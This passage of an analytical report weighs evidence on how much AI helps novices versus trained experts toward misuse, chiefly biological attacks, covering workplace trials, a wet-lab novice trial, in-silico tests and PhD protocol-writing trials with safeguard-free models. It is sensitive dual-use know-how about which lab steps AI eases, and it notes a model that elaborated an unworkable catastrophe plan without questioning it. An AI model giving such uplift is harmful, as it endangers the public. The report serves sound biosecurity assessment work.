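| Others | 200 million | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.1% → 1% | 0.002 → 0.04 |

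Without AI, the PhDs account for the most expected successes, despite being by far the smallest group. With AI, the science graduates account for about 70 per cent, because they far outnumber the PhDs and are much more capable than people with less training. On these figures, AI shifts the risk towards people with intermediate skill.

The result depends heavily on intent. Righetti thinks that without AI, a PhD is 30 times as likely to attempt an attack as someone in the least trained group. Applying that ratio to the worked example would raise the number of expert attackers from 0.2 to 6. With AI, they would then have 1.2 expected successes, compared with 0.86 for the novices.

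Righetti estimates that this future AI would raise the annual chance of such an epidemic from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, and the expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, if nobody took further precautions. If AI also helped people discover new viruses, expected deaths could reach 50,000 a year. The 14,000 estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of 1,200 to 305,000. The six experts and five accomplished forecasters who reviewed his work gave a median estimate of 8,000. He leaves out states and organised groups such as Aum, and suggests treating his results as a lower bound on biological risk from AI.

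States are difficult to fit into the formula because they may build a weapon without intending to use it. The forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* assigns most of the catastrophic risk to poorly resourced attackers. Its author thinks many people would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available, but that a state would be about as unlikely to use such a weapon deliberately as to use a nuclear one. The author attributes more than 80 per cent of the risk from state programmes to accidents and unauthorised releases. The author admits that the breakdown relies on "vibes and heuristics".

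The same author believes that bioterrorism has been rare mainly because it was technically hard. If so, AI may turn many people into attackers. But CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported after a workshop that the near absence of biological attacks has no good explanation. Participants thought the technical barriers seemed low, and suggested that the taboo against biological weapons may be stronger than people often presume, or that other weapons look more promising. If attacks are rare mainly because hardly anyone wants to use disease as a weapon, improving everyone's chance of success would have much less effect. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* adds that AI's help with planning and logistics makes bombings easier too, so biological weapons may not become more attractive by comparison.

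### The numbers argument and the early-warning argument

In 2026, a commenter on an online forum disputed a post claiming that researchers pay too much attention to novice uplift. The commenter cited the population figures in the worked example, 300 novices and 0.2 experts with intent, and suggested that the difference in numbers might outweigh the experts' greater chance of success.

The post accepted that there were far more potential attackers among novices, but argued that models would help people with partial expertise past their particular bottlenecks long before they could guide a complete beginner through difficult laboratory work. Researchers who wait for novice uplift to appear in trials would therefore learn of the danger too late. The post also cited Aum and the anthrax letters as evidence that some experts do have intent, and predicted that an expert's attempt would do much more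 damage than a novice's.

In the example, novices outnumber experts 1,500 to 1, so if intent and harm are equal, experts are the greater risk only if they are more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed. With AI, experts are 71 times as likely to succeed if novices' chance of success at each of the other steps is 0.2, but about 71,000 times as likely if it is 0.02. Determining which group is the greater risk therefore requires evidence about the steps at which novices fail, as well as the number of novices.

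The early-warning argument is about when to worry, so it could be right even if novices eventually cause most of the harm. It is a good reason to test experts and partly skilled people now, before novices can complete the whole task.

Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, argue that AI safety work focuses too much on a lone terrorist with a virus and too little on states and terrorist groups. Nelson also co-wrote the 2020 model in which powerful actors were the more likely culprits.

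The early-warning argument assumes that experts benefit first. They often will, but in the worked example they gain so much only because AI helps with their bottleneck. At a step where an expert already has a 0.8 chance of success, perfect advice would raise that chance by only a quarter, while a novice's chance could rise fivefold. A model that was good at basic instruction but poor at advanced problems might therefore help novices first, and a test on experts would not detect this.

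A test on experts could also trigger a warning too early, as Anthropic's original CB-2 threshold would have done if read literally. Almost any useful model will save experts time, so the test has to measure whether they can now complete a step that used to stop them.

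## Does AI help less skilled workers more than skilled ones?

Whether AI gets people past a step that used to stop them is easier to measure in ordinary jobs than in crime. Economists have randomly assigned AI tools to thousands of workers whose skill was already on record, which nobody can do with attackers. In some of these studies, AI helped the weakest workers most and closed much of the gap between them and the best. In others the gap grew, and in one the weakest participants ended up worse off.

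### Where the gap narrowed

The best-known result comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 workers at a large business software company as it introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies during chats, and workers could send, edit or ignore them. On average, workers with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour. Less skilled and less experienced workers resolved about 30 per cent more, while the best workers gained little speed and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't.

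Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant passed on the habits of the best workers. Weaker workers began to write more like stronger ones, who had little to gain from suggestions to do what they already did. Workers who had used the assistant kept some of their improvement during outages, when they had to work without it.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found a similar pattern in a randomised experiment with 5,940 support workers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. The weakest workers gained most, while the top fifth got worse. The top fifth received lower customer ratings and more of their customers came back with the same problem, apparently because the tool disrupted how they handled several chats at once. But all the workers had been in the job for less than a year, so the top fifth were talented newcomers rather than veterans.

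Both companies used models that are now years old, so the sizes of these effects are out of date, but the pattern has persisted for at least some tasks. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) describes a late 2025 experiment in which 1,174 Argentine adults answered an email from an imaginary boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. Without AI, the better educated scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread). With an assistant based on GPT-4.1, the gap was 0.139, about a quarter as large. Everyone then answered questions about the problem without AI. Among those who had used the assistant, the better educated scored 0.2 standard deviations higher.

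These people could all have attempted the task without help. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) also tested whether AI helps people do work they were never trained for, which is closer to the situation of a partly skilled attacker. They randomly gave AI to some of 673 final-year IT apprentices in Germany. On tasks chosen from outside the curriculum, AI raised performance by 26 to 31 percentage points. Apprentices who knew more about AI generally gained more.

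Help of this kind doesn't necessarily make someone an expert. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave 573 consultants data science problems that were outside their skills and that ChatGPT could not solve alone. Consultants with ChatGPT did better than those without it, but worse than professional data scientists. Afterwards, they were no better at answering technical questions on their own.

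### Where the gap widened

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya, giving a randomly chosen group a business adviser powered by GPT-4. In the published version, they detected no average effect on revenues or profits. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 per cent worse because of the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 per cent.

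The two groups differed in which of the AI's advice they chose to follow, but did not seem to differ in what they asked or in what it told them.

Some results from programming also show larger gains for experienced workers. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to spot AI-written functions in more than 30 million batches of code posted online. They estimated that AI had raised output by 3.6 per cent by the end of 2024, and that nearly all the gain went to experienced programmers. Beginners used AI in 37 per cent of their code, compared with 27 per cent for experienced programmers, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. The study was observational, and posted code is a rough measure of useful work.

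METR, a research organisation that studies what AI models can do, got a different result for experts in a randomised trial in early 2025 (Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract). Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. The trial had no beginners, so it can't show whether AI narrows the gap between them and experts, but it suggests that experts may gain nothing from AI on work they know very well.

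That result is now out of date too. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial were now 18 per cent faster with AI, and the new recruits were 4 per cent faster, though the margins of error on both figures include no effect. METR believes the true gain is larger. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, so the trial missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most.

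Asking experts how much AI helps them is easier than running a trial, but less reliable. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early this year, and the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. But programmers in the first trial had overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. Biologists' and hackers' own ratings of how much a model has helped them should be treated with the same caution.

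### Bounded tasks and wrong answers

The support workers and the Kenyan business owners both received advice from a language model and could ignore it, but their work was very different. A support chat is a bounded task with one customer, one problem and a short list of possible solutions. The Argentine exercise was also bounded, because everything needed to answer the boss's email was on the screen. A shop owner has to decide which problem to work on, and advice that suits one shop may harm another.

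They also differed in how soon they could discover a mistake. A customer who gets a useless reply usually complains within minutes. A shop owner who cuts prices on bad advice may not know for months, and even then can't be sure the price cut was to blame. People who already run a business well can reject some bad advice before acting on it, but for those who can't, more advice means more chances to make a mistake.

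This explanation fits the results, but no experiment has varied these conditions one at a time. The studies also differ in country, model and measure of skill.

A gap can also narrow and then widen again as AI improves. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) sets out a model in which a job has two tasks that depend on each other, and AI can do only one of them. In a simple version of this idea, a worker has skill $s_1$ at the first task and $s_2$ at the second, the AI has ability $a$ at the first, and the worker uses whichever is better:

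$$\text{output} = \max(a, s_1) \times s_2 .$$

Suppose a weaker worker has skills of 2 and 4, and a stronger one has skills of 8 and 6.

| AI's ability at the first task | Weaker worker's output | Stronger worker's output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 48 | 40 |
| 8 | 32 | 48 | 16 |
| 20 | 80 | 120 | 40 |
| 40 | 160 | 240 | 80 |

At first only the weaker worker benefits from using the AI, so the difference between the two workers shrinks. Once the AI is better than both of them at the first task, they both use it, and the difference grows again because the stronger worker's advantage at the second task matters more and more. But the ratio between them falls from 6 to 1.5 and stays there however good the AI gets. Whether AI is "levelling" can therefore depend on whether we measure the difference or the ratio. AI would have to take over the second task as well to remove the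 gap entirely.

### When AI does the work

Most of these studies tested AI that gives advice. Coding agents write, run and correct the code themselves, so the user doesn't need to know how to carry out a suggestion. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the largest source of evidence on who does well with them, analysed about 400,000 sessions with its agent Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it.

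Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, rather than how well they could program. An accountant who has never used Python but can say exactly which rules a script must enforce would count as an expert. Novices achieved what they wanted, with hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15 per cent of sessions, while users rated intermediate or above did so in 28 to 33 per cent. In sessions that ran into trouble, 19 per cent of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 per cent of other users. Occupation made much less difference, with success rates of about 30 per cent for people in software jobs and 26 per cent for everyone else.

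So a moderate understanding of the task seems to bring most of the benefit, and further expertise adds little. The evidence is only suggestive, because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. A user whose session went smoothly may have looked more expert than they were.

The analysis also included no one who worked without AI, so it measures how often people succeeded with the agent but not uplift, which is how much the agent improved their success rates. Suppose the agent raised novices' success rate from 1 to 15 per cent and experts' from 20 to 30 per cent. Experts would still succeed twice as often, but the agent would have helped novices more, with a gain of 14 percentage points compared with 10 for experts.

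*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a simple web game with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Students who knew more about web programming built better games with the chatbot, but novices' games were as accurate as experts' when they used the agent. However, students with the agent understood their own code much less well than those with the chatbot, and novices understood it least. When everyone then had to extend their game using only the chatbot, most of the agent group's lead disappeared.

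The students had exact written instructions for the game, so they needed little judgement. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson and Weidmann (2026) had 100 students look at sample applications, write their own prompts for an agent, test what it built and ask for changes. Students who were better at computer science did better, as did better writers. Agents seem to remove the need for skill in carrying out a plan sooner than the need for skill in choosing the plan and checking the result.

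### From workers to attackers

Most of the "novices" in these studies already had some skill. Employers had hired and trained the support workers, and the apprentices were about to qualify. In the context of misuse, they resemble partly skilled actors more than complete beginners, so the evidence that AI narrows skill gaps is strongest for people who already know something about the work.

Workers also had tools meant to help them, while an attacker may meet a refusal. Refusals probably hurt novices more, because novices need help with every step, including the plainly criminal ones, while an expert may need help only with parts that look like ordinary work.

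Some kinds of misuse give faster and clearer feedback than others. A fraudster soon knows whether the money has arrived. A hacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, though not always whether anyone has noticed it. Hacking is therefore probably the kind of misuse most like the work in the programming studies. Someone trying to make a biological weapon is closer to the Kenyan shop owner. They may not learn for weeks that advice was wrong, and they can't safely ask a specialist to check it.

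Even in fraud, a person who hands the work to an AI agent still has to use some judgement. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 647 Alibaba support workers in August 2024, some of whom supervised an AI agent that talked to customers directly. Supervisors could rescue a chat when the agent met a problem it couldn't solve, but they did much worse when they took over after a customer had become frustrated. Today's agents are far better, but a fraudster supervising hundreds of automated conversations might find it just as hard to win back a victim who had become suspicious.

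The biggest difference may be that employers care about average performance, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. In Anthropic's coding sessions, novices succeeded 15 per cent of the time and experts about 30 per cent. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that attackers had the same success rates and each made ten independent attempts with no penalty for failure. A novice's chance of at least one success would be $1 - 0.85^{10}$, or about 80 per cent, and an expert's would be about 97 per cent, so the expert's two-to-one advantage would almost disappear. If instead an attack had three stages that all had to work the first time, the advantage would double with each stage, to eight to one. The same uplift could therefore make novices nearly as dangerous as experts in fraud that can be repeated without penalty, but leave them far behind in an attack that allows no second try.

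## How far does AI take a novice in biology?

It looks hard for a novice to benefit from AI in laboratory biology, because mistakes can take weeks to show and much of the skill is physical. Until recently there was little evidence either way. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, asked teams to plan biological attacks and found no significant difference between teams with AI and teams with only the internet, but nobody had to carry out a plan. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot trial of hands-on work by ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no previous hands-on experience, but the trial was far too small to measure an effect.

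Active Site, a non-profit that tests how AI affects laboratory work, ran a much larger trial between June and August 2025. It gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory and let about half of them use the leading AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports that the novices with AI were no more likely to complete the work than those without it.

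### Active Site's trial

The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus and measuring the RNA in a sample. They used harmless stand-ins throughout, and materials from different tasks could not be combined to make anything dangerous. Growing cells, cloning and producing the virus were the core tasks, and the main outcome was the share of participants who completed all three.

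The novices in this trial had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half studied a subject related to biology, so they did not represent the general public. Some came close to having the "basic relevant technical background" in OpenAI's definition of a novice.

Active Site told participants what to achieve but not how. They had to work out a method, pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and teach themselves to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked. Everyone had internet access, but 76 participants had AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally filter dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group, and the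 people who judged the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In the table, a ratio above 1 means the AI group did better.

| Task | Internet alone | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
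| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. In that group, 80 per cent of those with AI succeeded in growing cells, compared with 63 per cent of those without.

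### What nine completions can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks, and if two more people with AI had finished, the AI group would have been ahead. Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial assuming that about 19 per cent would succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling, so it could have missed quite a large effect.

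In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. On this estimate, AI probably helps a little, might do nothing, and is unlikely to multiply the chance of success by more than about 2.6. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly expresses some confidence that there was no large effect, but reports signs of modest help.

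The successes were also concentrated in a few capable people, who tended to succeed at several tasks. Of the 23 people in the two groups who produced the virus, nine (39 per cent) also completed the cloning task, compared with 17 per cent of all participants. This concentration makes a large, mixed group more dangerous than its average suggests. Participants who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to grow cells successfully, but AI did not detectably help them more than it helped others.

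Prior biology experience also didn't detectably change how much AI helped. This is weak evidence that partly skilled people gain no more than beginners, because Hong and colleagues could test it only on growing cells, as too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. Hardly any participants had much experience either, and the typical one scored 3 or 4 out of 30 on a questionnaire about it.

The success rate without AI deserves as much attention as the difference between the groups. About one novice in 15 completed the core tasks using only websites and videos. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that experts had disagreed greatly about this baseline. Multiplying this rate by the number of potential attackers wouldn't reliably show how many could succeed, because Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the work and split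 it into separate tasks. An attacker would have to obtain everything and make the stages fit together.

### What forecasters expected

Before anyone knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to forecast them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the forecasts with the results.

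| | Internet alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew most about the work, but their median forecasts were the furthest off, perhaps because people who have practised a skill for years forget how hard it was to learn. There were only 17 virologists, so the difference could be chance. They mainly misjudged how well novices would do in general, with or without AI. Their medians imply that AI would make novices 1.33 times as likely to succeed, very close to the 1.32 that the combined model estimated for the core tasks. The full panel's medians imply that AI would more than double novices' chance of success.

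After seeing the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a very large outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Parry and colleagues also asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without. Given that fivefold uplift, their estimate of the risk roughly doubled, so they evidently thought that much of what prevents an outbreak is something other than a lack of the laboratory skills in the trial.

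### Which steps AI eased

People with AI tended to get further through the tasks, which a count of completed tasks doesn't show. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after liquid measurement into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step except the last one in the cloning task. They used a model to estimate the probability that AI helped people progress, which was between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

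AI seems to have helped most with getting started. Novices have to find out what kind of method a task needs before they can attempt it, and more people with AI got as far as an attempt. They also needed fewer tries to measure liquids accurately (a median of five, compared with eight) and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. These gains could matter outside a trial, where there is no eight-week limit. Righetti estimates that most would-be attackers give up within a few months, and early progress might persuade some to continue.

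AI helped much less with choosing the right materials for cloning than with growing cells. The AI group submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. To help with this task, the models had to analyse DNA sequences and recommend specific items, and they were often wrong. Growing cells mainly required step-by-step instructions, which the models gave well.

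Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped a model explain what went wrong. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, were not detectably better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Watching someone handle a dish of cells may teach things that a written answer can't. By the last week, people with AI found it less helpful than they had in the second week, while people without it had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

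### Answering questions without a laboratory

A study of computer-based tasks from the same period had a much more alarming result. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices difficult biology questions and coding problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. With AI, accuracy rose from about 5 to a little over 17 per cent, or roughly three and a half times. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87) compares their odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

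Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On a virology test, novices with AI averaged 28 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for experts and 5 per cent for novices without AI. Experts did better on the fourth, a molecular biology test, scoring 33 per cent to the novices' 25. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the results don't show that a novice with AI would outdo an expert with AI.

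The samples were small. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes without it. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding or design task each. Some participants had experience testing language models, so they may have known better than most novices how to question one. Still, AI raised scores on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the eighth, a virology design problem, everyone received the most important scientific paper in advance, and people with and without AI did about equally well. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed much of AI's advantage, which would mean that AI had been helping people find information. Missing instructions and some refusals by the models also affected that task.

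Novices with AI often did worse than the AI alone. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 per cent without a human, almost twice what novices achieved with AI. Participants who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher, so many novices were apparently overruling answers that were better than their own. On some tests, however, novices with AI did better than the models alone.

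Both studies used models of the same generation, so better AI can't explain why one found a large effect and the other didn't. A test question comes with the problem identified and described in an expert's words, whereas a novice in the laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, decide what might be relevant and describe it without knowing the vocabulary. Routine laboratory work also involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests built from published figures may miss, as OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) points out.

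Deferring to the model can also hurt a novice. On the test questions, someone who knew little usually did well to follow it. In the cloning task, following it could ruin weeks of work, and the novice couldn't reliably tell which kind of problem they were facing.

Practical work also requires many correct answers in a row. If a novice with AI has a 17 per cent chance of answering a question this hard correctly, they would get three in a row right only about once in 200 tries, although many questions in practice are easier.

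### Wrong advice in the cloning task

Many readers took the Active Site result as proof that hands-on skill was the obstacle. In November 2026, researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent catastrophic pandemics, checked this against the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes what they found in the cloning task.

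Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them, which requires only analysis. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials and, according to the original analysis, 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so the laboratory work looked like the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 participants used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four others used the right pieces with an unsuitable method. The remaining 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. So the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29), rather than the 21 per cent (12 of 56) it had seemed to be.

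The 41 per cent success rate is an upper estimate for novices in general, because people who found a workable plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. The other 31 might have failed there even with good advice. If all 60 had begun with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. AI would have appeared to give substantial uplift, since only 14 people in the internet group completed the task.

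Better cloning advice alone could not have transformed the main result. Only 14 people in the AI group produced the virus, so at most 18 per cent of the group could have completed all three core tasks, though that would still have been nearly three times the internet group's rate.

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models made several important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models were also worse at handling poorly written questions, which would hurt novices in particular. The reanalysis considerably weakens the comforting interpretation of the trial, because a newer model can fix bad advice. It doesn't establish how much better novices would do with a newer model, since they would still have to carry out the advice.

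### Is tacit knowledge a barrier?

The broader dispute is about tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that it is a real barrier. She describes biology as a trade learned by apprenticeship, through repeated failure beside someone experienced. Even moving liquid from one container to another takes practice, and written instructions to do it "gently" can't convey how gently. Contamination is a bigger problem than in chemistry because stray organisms multiply. A novice may not understand for weeks why a culture has died.

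Olvera's main historical example is Aum Shinrikyo's failure with anthrax. The cult's mistakes included starting with a harmless strain. This is weaker evidence than it first seems, because choosing the wrong strain and failing to check it are mistakes of judgement that an adviser could point out in a sentence. A reader who had worked with DNA objected to the essay on similar grounds, calling Aum's failure freakish incompetence. The reader thought basic coordination and first-year university knowledge would be enough for most of the handling Olvera describes.

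*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills that take vastly different amounts of time to learn. The paper gives rough estimates of these times from SecureBio scientists with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
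| Following a procedure correctly and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that expert judgement, at the bottom of the table, is a real barrier. But they think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which American universities teach to many thousands of biology students every year. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, likewise warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows how far a determined individual can get, but unlike someone working with a pathogen,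 he did not have to keep his materials alive.

The trial partly supports each side. It fits badly with the simple view that AI helps with thinking but not with physical work. Growing cells was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the novices managed it with the internet alone, and AI helped most clearly with that task. Cloning included a step that someone could do entirely on a screen, but AI's help fell short there. On the other hand, fewer than one person in five produced the virus, even with AI, a supplied laboratory and unlimited attempts. In eight weeks, most participants learned some of the skills but not all of them.

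Being good at each task might not be enough either. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that threat assessments also underestimate how hard it is to integrate the stages of a weapons project and keep it running. Active Site deliberately separated the stages, so its trial can't test this claim. The argument applies better to weapons programmes, which have to produce and deliver a weapon reliably, than to one person trying to start an epidemic with a contagious virus.

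### What newer models might change

The most capable models now do far better on biology questions than those in the trial, but they are still uneven at the judgement an experienced supervisor would provide. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects and asked them to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 40 per cent of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed, but a novice usually couldn't supply such a hint, as an expert could. However, these decisions, in drug discovery and genomics, call for more originality than copying a documented procedure.

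Automation could remove some of the physical work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments on DNA. The person making the request needs less skill, but people still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some breakdowns. Nobody there tested the system with novices or on dangerous work. For now, this kind of laboratory relies on the expertise of its staff, who could also refuse a suspicious request.

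Active Site's estimate of AI's effect is therefore best read as an estimate for mid-2025 models used by people with little practice at using them. In its account of the trial, METR warns that the result may understate what AI could do in the real world, where people have longer to learn how to get good help from it, and recommends repeating such trials about twice a year. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7 per cent of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11 per cent in 2030. They made those forecasts before the reanalysis showed how many people had entered the laboratory with a plan that could not work. If newer models correct most of those plans, 7 per cent is probably too low.

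## How much does AI add for trained biologists?

Trained biologists can ask a model more precise questions than the novices in Active Site's trial could, and they can spot more of its mistakes. They also have less to gain because they already know much of what it could tell them. Most of the recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which asked biologists with PhDs to plan difficult projects using its models, generally in versions without the usual safeguards. All the work was on paper, so it shows how much AI helps experts plan an experiment but provides little evidence of whether the experiment would succeed.

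### A protocol with 18 ways to fail

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which PhD-level biologists each had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a known but difficult virus. None had a background in biological weapons or in defending against them, so for this task they were closer to partly skilled actors than to experts. Graders checked the protocols for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

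| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview without a biologist | 5 | 4.0 |

Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable. The group with Mythos Preview averaged well above that, and nobody produced a complete protocol. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, as did the best one written with Opus 4.6.

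The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than another six biologists who had only the internet. It earned about 64 per cent of the available marks, compared with 37 per cent for the internet group. This is decent evidence that AI improves experts' plans, but six people are too few to show by how much. If one biologist in the internet group had made six more critical failures, the group's average would have risen by one.

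The comparison between models is less reliable. Biologists using Opus 4.6 averaged one more critical failure than those using the older Opus 4.5. This may be chance, or it may have helped the Opus 4.5 group that they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Some of the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview could also be chance.

The five protocols that Mythos Preview wrote alone scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of those written by biologists using the same model, so the biologists seem to have added little. A novice might therefore be able to get a similar document just by asking for it, which may make this the most important result for comparing novices and experts. However, five protocols is a small sample, and the model had extra tools that a novice might not know how to set up.

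Anyone who followed a protocol with four fatal mistakes exactly would fail just as surely as with seven. Fewer mistakes help only someone who can find and correct the rest. If a person catches each mistake with probability $c$, independently of the others, the chance of catching all $m$ of them is $c^m$. Suppose an expert catches 90 per cent of mistakes and a less skilled person catches half:

| | Seven mistakes | Four mistakes |
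|---|---|---|
| Expert ($c = 0.9$) | 48% | 66% |
| Less skilled person ($c = 0.5$) | 0.8% | 6% |

The better protocol makes the less skilled person eight times as likely to end up with a workable plan, and the expert only 1.4 times as likely. But the expert's chance rises by 18 percentage points, and the less skilled person's by about 5. If equal numbers of each tried, most of the additional workable plans would come from experts.

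In Anthropic's second trial, which required more originality, ten PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Outside experts graded the plans. There was no group without AI, so the graders used their own judgment to rate how much the model had helped. They judged that no plan was both likely to succeed and helped a lot by the model, and they found technical gaps in even the best plans. The model had sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

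### Where the user knows least

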